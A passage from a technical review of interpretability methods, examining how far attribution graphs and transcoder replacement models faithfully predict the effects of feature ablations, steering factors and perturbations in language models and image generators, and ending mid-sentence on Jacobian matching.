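Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why effects after the intervention range can differ from the graph. A direct effect may be real but too weak to show against mechanisms that the graph omits, or an indirect effect may not exist in the original model. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, since outputs are easy to interpret and don't depend on how a transcoder reads the residual stream. Output changes are weaker evidence when the feature is in a late layer and writes directly towards an output token. Suppressing a "say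 Austin" feature removes a push towards "Austin" by construction, and only the few remaining layers could prevent the token's probability from falling.

Testing predictions that something will not change adds useful evidence. On the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the "Texas" features largely unaffected. General damage to the model would probably have weakened both groups each time. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar separation on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups act through parallel paths.

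### How well influence ranks real effects

Case studies cover a few links at a time. Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader experiments, each on 20 prompts, in which they ablated every feature in turn and compared the results with the graph.

The first experiment measured the effect of ablating each feature as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the feature, and repeated this over different layer ranges. It compared three predictors of the effect: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output and its influence on the output. On logarithmic scales, influence had the highest correlation with the effect, followed by the direct edge, then activation.

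Influence's advantage over the direct edge, which ignores every path through other features, suggests that the graph's multi-step paths correspond to something in the original network. But the baselines are weak, because many early features have little direct connection to the output, and almost any measure that counted longer paths would rank them better than the direct edge does. A stricter test would compare these results with influence computed on a graph with the same edge weights shuffled among the nodes.

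The second experiment measured the effect of one feature on another. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature over layers $i$ to $i+2$, where $i$ is the layer it reads from, and recorded how much the downstream features changed relative to their original activations. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the effect averaged 0.72 across the prompts.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.72 means roughly that, given two random pairs of features, the pair with the larger influence in the graph also has the larger effect 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This conversion assumes that influence and effect follow a joint bell curve after rescaling. In the three scatter plots that Ameisen and colleagues published, few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or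 a small influence with a large effect. They conclude that influence is a fairly good proxy for real effects.

Some of this agreement comes from direct edges that were certain to pass the test. A target that reads at layer $i+3$ or earlier receives from a source in layer $i$ only what the source wrote in layers $i$ to $i+2$, and the experiment changes all of that. The transcoder for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers. If active features were spread evenly over them, about a third of all pairs in different layers would be at most three layers apart.

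The choice of patching range can also lower the correlation. Influence counts paths through intermediate features, but constrained patching blocks those paths inside the range. For distant targets, influence includes everything the source writes to the layers before the target, while the ablation removes only what it writes to the first three. Ameisen and colleagues call the choice of range arbitrary. Reporting the correlation separately for each distance between source and target would show how well the graph predicts knock-on effects. The correlation would probably fall with distance, as the agreement between whole models does.

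### The same test on image generators

*DifFRACT* (June 2026) repeats the feature-to-feature test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which refines noise into a picture in four steps. In the layers studied, the model processes the prompt's text and the picture in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each attribution graph explains the activation of one target feature in one stream at one step.

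The study tests the graphs of 86 targets, of which 51 are image features and 35 text features. For each graph the procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the features in the graph by their total influence on the other features, and keep the top 30.
2. Ablate one of them in the original generator, by subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the MLP output at its own position.
3. Run the generator and record how far the input of each of the other 29 features moves.
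4. Repeat for all 30, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, and correlate the size of the change with the influence.

Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so at most half of the 870 pairs can have nonzero influence. The study discards pairs in which both the influence and the effect are practically zero, so each correlation uses at most 435 pairs.

Several conditions are harder than in the language-model experiment. The generator's attention, normalization and later MLPs can all change in response to the ablation, so even a direct edge can mispredict the effect, for instance if attention shifts. The 30 features are also the most influential in the graph, and leaving out weak features usually lowers a rank correlation because it removes the easy comparisons between strong and negligible effects.

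The correlations for image targets were still close to the language-model result, while those for text targets were lower. The study later ran the same test on two other generators, with 20 image targets at four noise levels each.

| Generator | Targets | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Median Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
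| FLUX.1[dev] | Image | 80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image | 80 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The averages hide large differences between graphs. For FLUX.1[schnell], the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 for image targets and from 0.32 to 0.73 for text targets, so a researcher cannot assume that a single graph is as accurate as the average. The correlation also depends on the stage of image generation. As the noise decreased, it rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on FLUX.1[dev] and fell from 0.68 to 0.50 on SD3.5-medium.

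The 86 targets come from the study's case studies, and *DifFRACT* notes that they are not an independent sample. Nobody picked the pairs within each graph by hand, so the test is much less selective than a case study. But graphs that seemed worth a case study may be more accurate than typical ones.

### What a correlation leaves out

Both feature-to-feature experiments compare the sizes of effects but not their signs (whether one feature strengthens or weakens another), so a graph would get the same score even if it had every sign wrong.

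The signs of the edges can be the most useful part of a graph. In the graph of a cat feature, *DifFRACT* identifies a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. It proposes that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, which an unsigned correlation could neither support nor contradict. When the researchers suppressed the dog features on prompts that asked for a dog, the dog disappeared in 29 of 36 pictures, but a cat appeared in only one. Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat. Doing both, with weaker factors, produced a cat in 36% of the pictures. This result supports the negative edges, but it doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution because the strengths also changed.

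Correlations also don't measure the absolute size of effects. If every real effect were ten times smaller than the graph implied, the Spearman and Pearson correlations would stay the same. Influence cannot predict absolute size because it is a unitless share of a node's inputs. These tests therefore cannot detect the errors in response size that dominate the whole-model comparison over long distances.

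The pairs come from the graph, which contains only features that were active on the prompt. An ablation may switch on features that were inactive, or change something for which the dictionary has no feature, and the score includes neither effect. So the test can show that the graph ranks its links well, but it gives little information about how many links are missing.

The ablation method may also affect the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined an earlier kind of circuit, a set of attention heads that a language model uses to work out which person in a sentence receives an object. The standard check replaces the activations outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. Using values from another prompt gave a lower score than using an average over prompts, though the difference was statistically significant only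 for ablations of whole components, not single connections. Replacing activations at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specified, also lowered the score. The number of prompts in the average affected the score too. Ablating transcoder features to zero is easier to justify, since zero is their usual value, but nobody seems to have checked how the 0.72 depends on this choice.

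In FLUX.1[schnell], the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was higher than the Spearman correlation, at 0.77 against 0.68 for image targets and 0.74 against 0.55 for text targets. Pearson is higher because a few pairs with high influence have correspondingly large effects and dominate it. Among pairs with low or medium influence, effects can differ by a factor of ten or more at the same influence, which lowers the Spearman correlation because it gives every pair equal weight. This scatter was wider in the text graphs. A researcher can therefore trust a graph's few strongest links more than its ordering of the rest.

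### Two case studies with mixed results

The addition 36 + 59 is a rare case where we can check a precise prediction. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") and in 9 ("_9") feed a feature for that combination of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. The paths combine to produce 95.

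When the researchers set the "_6" features to the negative of their original activations, the features along the last-digit path weakened and the size estimate changed little. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about such explanations of the digits.

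Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, as the graph's separate paths predict. The explanation of the last digit, that the network uses the remaining digit twice, goes beyond what the graph implies and was right for one of the two answers. If the last digits had been random, at least one would have matched 19% of the time, so the 98 is weak evidence for the explanation. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. This is much stronger evidence for the two-path structure than either answer.

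In the acronym prompt, the result of an intervention depended on its strength. Suppressing the features that promote an A in the second position ("say _A") had only a minor effect on the score for "DAG" at a factor of −1, but a visible effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues offer two reasons for the weak effect. The "say _A" group contains a single feature, while the corresponding "say D_" group contains six, and "say _A" affects the output only indirectly, through features that promote "DA". Both reasons are plausible and consistent with the graph. But the graph did not specify a strength, and the prediction that suppressing this group would lower the score for "DAG" nearly failed at −1.

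### Large factors and the search over layers

The acronym factor is small compared with those in later work. Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, an open model, by multiplying the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to 10 times their original values. The top answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. They also made the model switch from Spanish to English by multiplying its Spanish features by −2. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a pipeline that groups features automatically and uses default factors of −2 for suppression and 20 for amplification. The picture experiments in *DifFRACT* use factors from −15 to −80.

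Multiplying a feature's activation by $M$ reduces the feature's output by $1-M$ times its original value. A factor of −5 therefore causes a change six times as large as removing the feature.

| Experiment | Factor | Change, as a multiple of the feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | 0 | 1 |
| Most groups in the acronym and addition prompts | −1 | 2 |
| Spanish features in Gemma-2 2B | −2 | 3 |
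| "Texas" features in Gemma-2 2B | −4 | 5 |
| "say _A" in the acronym prompt | −5 | 6 |
| Image-generator case studies | −15 to −80 | 16 to 81 |

Large factors weaken the evidence in two ways. They put the network into states it never reaches on normal text, where the output may change because the network is disrupted rather than because the feature has the proposed role. And if removing a feature has no noticeable effect, the output on that prompt did not depend on that feature alone. On the second point, Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a requirement, because several mechanisms often contribute to an output in parallel, and a mechanism can be important even if others make up for its loss.

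Their explanation for large factors, that interventions capture the mechanisms only partly, is plausible because an intervention covers only part of the layers to which a feature writes, and individual features often contribute only part of a concept. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. If the suppressed features carry a share $f$ of the network's signal for a concept, cancelling the whole signal requires $f(1-M) = 1$, or

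$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

A group that carried half the signal would need a factor of −1, and one that carried a sixth would need −5, so the explanation is adequate for the language-model experiments. It is harder to apply to a factor of −80, which would mean that the features carried only slightly more than 1% of the signal.

The formula also suggests a way to test whether missing features are the reason large factors are needed. If they are, changing more of the features that represent the same concept should allow smaller factors. If the required factor stays large, the graph might overstate the role of those features, or small changes might have little effect on the network, as the plateau experiments suggest.

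Controls of the same strength can separate a specific effect from general damage to the model. In a study of rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme such as "rabbit" at the line break, before starting the second line. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, boosted a "green" feature, and repeated the intervention at each token of the text. It affected the final word only when applied at the line break. An intervention that only disrupted the model would probably have had some effect at other tokens too. In *DifFRACT*, suppressing the cat features in the text stream during the first two steps of image generation removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. The graphs had predicted this, because nearly all the influence came from text features at the first step and very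 little at the last.

A stricter control is to compare features that researchers choose in different ways. Image generators tend to draw a white stop sign as red, and *DifFRACT* tries to correct such errors by suppressing a red feature and three other features at a factor of −80. The red feature and the factor were the same in every condition, and one annotator labelled 240 pictures per condition without knowing which condition each picture came from.

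| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No companions | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's tokens | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

At this strength, the choice of features determines whether the intervention corrects the picture or ruins it. The graph's features were better at leaving the object intact than features that were active together with the red one. They also produced the requested colour slightly more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Testing only the graph's features would have made the graph seem responsible for the success, although simply counting co-activations finds features that work nearly as well. The graph's advantage in colour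 was larger on the two other generators (82% against 63%, and 66% against 41%), as judged by a vision-language model on pictures whose originals were red.

Searching for the layer range with the largest effect also favours the prediction, because researchers then report the best of several results. Some choice of range is unavoidable, since a range that ends before the layers where a feature does most of its writing would miss its effect. Hanna and colleagues, for example, chose layers 16 to 21 of Gemma-2 2B by hand, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect, which leaves only the last four of the model's 26 layers to respond freely.

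The graph can help with the choice. When it predicts where an effect should level off and where it should decline, as in the "Analytics" experiment, a researcher can test the prediction against the whole curve and does not need to pick its highest point. Fixing other choices in advance also limits the problem. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before they measured any effects, so they could not redraw a group to fit the result.

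In an experiment on a baseball bat, *DifFRACT* took two sets of five features from a single graph. One set responded to the words "baseball bat" and the other to related words such as "batter" and "glove". *DifFRACT* then applied each set, unchanged, at a factor of −15 to 16 prompts with three random seeds each. An annotator labelled the pictures without knowing the condition. Suppressing the related-word features preserved the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of the pictures, compared with 27.1% for the "baseball bat" features. Suppressing the "baseball bat" features replaced or removed the object in 45.8%, compared with 6.3% for the related-word features. Ranking features by their activation on the words "baseball bat" would not have found the related-word features.

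## What reconstruction scores miss

A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs closely without computing them in the same way, as toy models with a known mechanism show. Researchers still often judge transcoders by their reconstruction score because interventions on the original network are slow and cover only a few features at a time, while the score is quick to compute and training already optimizes it. The score also seems informative about mechanism, since a transcoder that matches the MLP on millions of tokens presumably works in a similar way.

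### A feature that memorizes one input

Olah's toy model of August 2025 is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input compute this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input has a fixed chance of being a random number between −1 and 1 and is otherwise zero. A transcoder recovers the neurons almost exactly from this data. Olah then repeated one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, throughout the training set. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a new feature that adds

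$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. It activates on $p$ and writes $p$, and Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The absolute-value layer has no special treatment for $p$, so the transcoder has memorized something that the layer did not.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product on $p$ is 3, the activation is 1 and the output is $(1, 1, 1)$ on the first three coordinates, which is exactly right. Lowering the first input by 0.1 changes the original's outputs to $(0.9, 1, 1)$, because each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, the same change lowers the dot product to 2.9 and the activation to 0.9, so all three outputs fall to 0.9. The cosine similarity between the two responses is 0.58 and the NMSE is 2, twice that of a model that did not respond.

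The error in the replacement model's response depends on the direction of the perturbation. The table assumes that, for the first three inputs, no other feature is active near $p$.

| Change to the first three inputs | Original's response | Transcoder's response | Cosine similarity | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0, 0) | (−0.1, 0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.58 | 2 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 1 | 4 |
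| (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 1 |

An attribution graph on $p$ would have no error nodes and only one feature, so it would look excellent, but it would show each of the three inputs driving all three outputs, whereas the layer has three separate paths. Olah draws the same contrast with Jacobians. The layer's Jacobian is diagonal, so each output depends only on its own input, while the datapoint feature makes each output depend on inputs that should be irrelevant to it.

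Olah found that the datapoint feature forms only when a data point $p$ is repeated and active features are penalized. The ordinary solution uses three features on $p$, while the datapoint feature handles it alone, so if $p$ is 5% of the data, memorizing it lowers the average number of active features per example by 0.1. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature formed.

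The ordinary features also have to stay inactive on $p$, and in Olah's experiment they rotated until they did. For example, a feature that computes $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$ gives −1 on $p$, and it still gives exactly $x_1$ whenever the other two inputs are zero. But staying inactive on $p$ makes it less accurate on some inputs where $x_2$ or $x_3$ is nonzero. If $x_2$ is −0.5 and the other two are zero, it activates at 0.5 although $x_1$ is zero.

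Both conditions are likely to hold for language models, since transcoder training penalizes active features and large text collections repeat many passages. But language models memorize passages too, and a datapoint feature that copies the network's own memory is faithful. The feature looks the same whether or not the network memorized the passage, so telling the two cases apart requires changing the input and comparing the transcoder's response with the network's. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence, but the example's arithmetic is enough to show that the problem can occur.

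### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example with two layers. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

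If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of these nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream.

A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. With enough sparsity pressure, it activated no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table instead. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false.

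Making a change between the two layers shows the missing step. The study does not report this comparison, but it can be derived from the published weights and features. When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, and $d = -1$, we have $e = g = 1$ and $f = h = 0$. We can then set $e$ to zero in the residual stream after the first layer.

| State | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | Original's $i$ | CLT's $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
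| Unperturbed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e$ removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original network recomputes $i$ from the changed values and gets $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The CLT's first-layer features read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which have not changed, so their contribution to the second layer stays the same. The CLT's answer therefore remains 1, unless an inactive second-layer feature activates in this unfamiliar state.

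The CLT's second-layer output does not respond when $e$ is removed, so its NMSE there is 1. On the residual stream, the CLT would get a cosine of 0.71 and an NMSE of 0.5, because both responses include the removal of $e$ itself. A researcher who scored only the residual stream could mistake this for partial agreement, although the CLT reproduces none of the second layer's computation.

The derivation also bears on an objection from a reader of the study's online version, who cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reader wanted to see inputs, such as values other than +1 and −1, on which the CLT and the network give different outputs. One of the researchers answered that two procedures can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and schoolbook multiplication do. Removing $e$ causes the CLT to make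 a wrong prediction about the network, which meets the reader's standard without a new input.

Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since one layer is enough to compute the function. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, which it did in two steps.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

In the faithful solution, a second-layer feature must activate whenever the expression is true, which adds to the penalty. In the shortcut, first-layer features that are already active also write to the second layer. If the penalty depends only on the number of active features, this extra writing doesn't increase it.

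Many CLTs use a penalty that also grows with the length of a feature's decoder vectors, treated as one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{N}$, while the lengths for $N$ separate single-layer features would add up to $N$. For nine layers, the penalty is based on a length of 3 instead of 9.

A tanh penalty can make the discount larger. In one of their training pipelines, Shabalin and Piotrowski multiply the activation, the decoder length and a constant, then apply tanh, which levels off at 1. If the product is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is 0.96. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer adds only 0.03, whereas a new feature of the same strength would add another 0.96.

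Shallow solutions usually need more features than deep ones, but the sparsity penalty does little to push training towards the real structure, because it depends on how many features are active at once. For the AND of $n$ XORs, the hand-built design needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while a lookup table needs a feature for each of the $2^n$ input combinations that make the expression true. With two XORs, that is 5 neurons against 4 features, and with ten it is 21 against 1,024. But the table activates very few features at once, so only the size of the dictionary limits it. This may be one more reason why larger dictionaries do not agree better under perturbation.

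### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small by training CLTs and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer on 100 million tokens. In the CLTs, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the PLTs the number was similar across layers. They trained both types jointly on a loss summed over all layers, so the difference probably comes from the CLTs' cross-layer decoders.

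Researchers built attribution graphs for 60 prompts on Gemma 2 2B, using an open cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and an open set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In the PLT graphs, the share of positive influence on the top output token grew roughly in proportion to depth. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

Both results match the prediction, but neither shows that the early features are wrong. CLTs are designed to represent a concept once when several layers build it up together, so a successful CLT would also move activity towards early layers. The researchers acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

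The most specific example is a passage from the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The graph suggests that the model applies its general grammar and adds a small memorized correction.

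The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active on almost everything, which suggests pure memorization.

The researchers tested whether the verb-list features were specific to the licence by using a language model to write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features activated in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. Reversing them at 0.7 times their strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar reversal worked on an invented licence.

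This is evidence that the features represent a general concept, but weaker evidence that the network uses that concept as an intermediate step, because one of the features is in the last layer and the other is three layers earlier. Features this late act almost directly on the output, so reversing one that promotes present-tense verbs would lower the score of "sell" in almost any case.

The researchers acknowledge that the true mechanism in Gemma 2 2B is unknown, so the model might really use a lookup table and the PLT might have invented the grammar. They also note that lookup tables may not be feasible in problems with more than 16 possible inputs. One reader objected that the licence example shows only that a CLT missed a middle-layer feature in one case. The researchers answered that the loss function encourages such omissions in general, and that they were working on more cases.

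Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two other open CLTs. The more of its output a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They suggest the cross-layer connections may not be faithful, but a concept that several layers compute together would produce the same pattern, since no single neuron would represent it.

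### How much matching every layer helps

Olah notes that a transcoder has to predict the true output of every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original network's. The XOR network illustrates this limit. The researchers also trained PLTs on it, and these reconstructed both layers perfectly too. Their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and activated only when the expression was true, so a change to $e$ would reach the PLT's second layer, as it does in the original.

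A PLT could have avoided this outcome under the same limit. The residual stream at the second layer still contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so a PLT could have learned four features that recognize the true combinations directly from the inputs, with the same reconstruction and the same number of active features. Matching every layer's output determines what each layer must write, but not which parts of the residual stream it reads.

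*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares learned features with the true ones in a model whose true features are known. A transcoder reached an NMSE of 0.01 on MLP outputs, but the vectors that its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. Sparse autoencoders did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a cosine of 0.465 at best. The results support Olah's argument that predicting a layer's function constrains the features, but they also show that a transcoder can closely reproduce a layer's outputs with features that only roughly match the true ones.

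Average scores are also a poor guide to behaviour on unusual inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification, which proves limits on a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs, to bound the gap between GPT-2 and its sparse replacements on adversarial inputs. The gap was substantial in every layer, grew with depth, and was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. The gaps found by actual attacks also grew with depth, so an overcautious verifier cannot explain the growth. Adversarial inputs are far from ordinary text, so these results give an outer limit on the gap, not its size on a typical prompt.

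### Neurons against transcoders

The replacement with the lowest reconstruction error does not always predict the network's behaviour best. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this with a replacement built from the MLP's own neurons. In current open models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they treat each neuron as two units, one per sign. On each token they keep only the 32 to 128 most active neurons and set the rest to zero. The result resembles a narrow transcoder that needs no training.

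On its own, this pruned MLP is a poor replacement. In Gemma 3 4B it left more than 100% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers then added one trained matrix that adjusts the pruned output, and compared the result with transcoders on two scores:

- **Reconstruction:** the fraction of the variance in the MLP's output that the replacement leaves unexplained.
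- **Output match:** the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the replacement model and the original.

Across several model families, the corrected neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs worse. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output made the neurons reconstruct better than the transcoders, but did not improve their match to the original's predictions. Some of the detail captured by better reconstruction therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

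The comparison of output match slightly favored the correction, because its training included the KL divergence itself, while the transcoders came from public releases or standard training. A similar adjustment might have improved the transcoders too. The comparison still shows that the two scores, neither of which involves a perturbation, can rank the same replacements differently.

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closer to a perturbation test with their Jacobian results, which compare how each replacement would respond to a very small change. They split each transcoder's Jacobian into the contributions of features that copy single neurons and those of the rest, and they report the Jacobian cosine for Gemma 3 4B.

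| Features included | Jacobian cosine with the MLP |
|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Only features that copy a single neuron | about 0.3 |
| Only the other features | about 0.05 |

In the later layers of this model, neuron copies make up about 53% of active features. The rest help reconstruct the output but add almost nothing to the match in slopes. In the six Gemma transcoders examined, the most active neurons, without any trained correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder in late layers.

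The Jacobian cosine favours neurons over transcoder features. Olah expects a concept spread over ten neurons to produce one strong direction in the Jacobian and nine weak ones, which come from the other concepts those neurons help represent. If the weak directions are 0.3 times as strong as the main one, a transcoder feature that captured the concept perfectly would have a cosine of only 0.74 with the Jacobian, whereas the ten neurons would also reproduce the weak directions and score 1. A low score could therefore mean that a feature is cleaner than the neurons, though 0.05 is far below the 0.74 in this example.

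Features that do not copy neurons also tend to depend on the random starting weights. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in these weights and looked for features that appeared in both. In most of the TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active per token, more than half of the shared features were neuron copies. A dictionary of a million features contained only about 22,000 shared ones, close to the 20,480 obtained by counting each of the layer's neurons once for each sign.

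Results for JumpReLU transcoders, the type Ameisen and colleagues used, weaken this conclusion. At 262,000 features, they had about 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron copies, so many features recur without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features. Transcoders also represent some things that neurons do not. In Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 common two-word phrases responded most strongly to that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

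Shabalin and Piotrowski also intervened on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. They found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the MLP's output. They then subtracted the contributions of different groups from the original MLP's output and measured addition accuracy.

| What they removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
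| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features closest to the neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

They regard the 24 as probable artifacts of incomplete training, but in their own results, removing the 24 along with the 63 lowers accuracy by a further 45 points. The 24 may carry a part of the signal that matters only once the rest is gone.

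Shabalin and Piotrowski say they tested only first-order faithfulness (the Jacobian), not faithfulness under interventions. Nobody seems to have perturbed a replacement model built from corrected neurons and compared its response with the original model's over several layers. If neurons agreed better than transcoders over several layers too, the argument for transcoders would mainly be their readability.

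Scores for attribution graphs are also inconclusive, because they depend on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four types of transcoder on 100 prompts. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token, against 360 for the TopK versions, because more active features give the graph more paths around the error nodes. The pruned neurons, once corrected, match the original's outputs better than transcoders do, but graphs built from them have lower replacement scores than graphs built from the Gemma transcoders when 10 to 100 units are active per token.

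### What an output match can vouch for

Some recent circuit studies still check their replacement models only on unperturbed prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* traces how Qwen-3 models store facts from a conversation, decide whether to update them, and use them in answers. It tests whether its replacement models are faithful by comparing their outputs with those of the original models on 50 prompts for each of the three operations, at four model sizes. The top tokens matched at least 97% of the time, and the KL divergence was below 0.003. At the smallest and largest sizes, the replacement and original models disagreed on about 2 of 150 prompts.

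A poor match between a replacement model and the original network is a clear warning, but a close match does not show that the two take the same steps. The CLT for the XOR network agrees with the network on every possible input but leaves out one of its two steps.

The description of the check also leaves out whether the replacement models ran with their error terms. If they did, near-perfect agreement would follow largely from how the models were built and would provide little information about the transcoders. Without the error terms, the result is much more impressive, though it still concerns only the unperturbed output.

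The study also tests its circuits by removing the ten most important features of each one and comparing the effect with that of removing random features from the same layers. For most models, removing the circuit's features changed the answer much more. However, these removals test the original network only if they were made inside it, and the appendix is inconsistent about this. One part describes them as interventions on the replacement model, while another describes adding the change to the MLP's output.

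The difference between matching outputs and matching mechanisms matters most for one of the study's negative findings. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, removing the ten features had no detectable effect on storing facts or answering from them, and the researchers rule out poor transcoders because the outputs match. But the transcoders could still have divided the computation among many features, so that no ten of them mattered much. This happened to some extent in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the effect for storing facts rose from 0.22 to 0.36 as the number of removed features grew from 10 to 100.

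## Training replacement models to respond as the original does

Standard training does not directly optimize a transcoder to respond to perturbations as the MLP does, because the loss scores only its outputs on unperturbed inputs. Researchers have proposed several ways to train for this. Most have been tested only on toy models or described only in preliminary write-ups, and nobody seems to have run the layer-by-layer perturbation test on a replacement model trained in any of these ways.

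### Jacobian matching

Olah suggests adding a penalty on the difference between the two layers' Jacobians, the matrices of slopes that give each layer's response to a very small change:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, so the penalty squares every entry of the difference and adds them up.

Comparing weights directly would not work, because layers with different weights can compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves its contribution to the layer's output unchanged. The Jacobian depends on the product of the input and output weights, so it stays the same too.

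The local replacement model holds the error term, $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, constant. The Jacobian of this term is the difference that the penalty measures, so Jacobian matching trains the transcoder to make this approximation nearly correct close to the training inputs.

The full penalty is expensive. Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, so the Jacobian of one MLP on one token has about 6.6 million entries. Olah replaces it with an estimate that uses a random vector $v$. Let $D$ be the difference between the two Jacobians, and let the entries of $v$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

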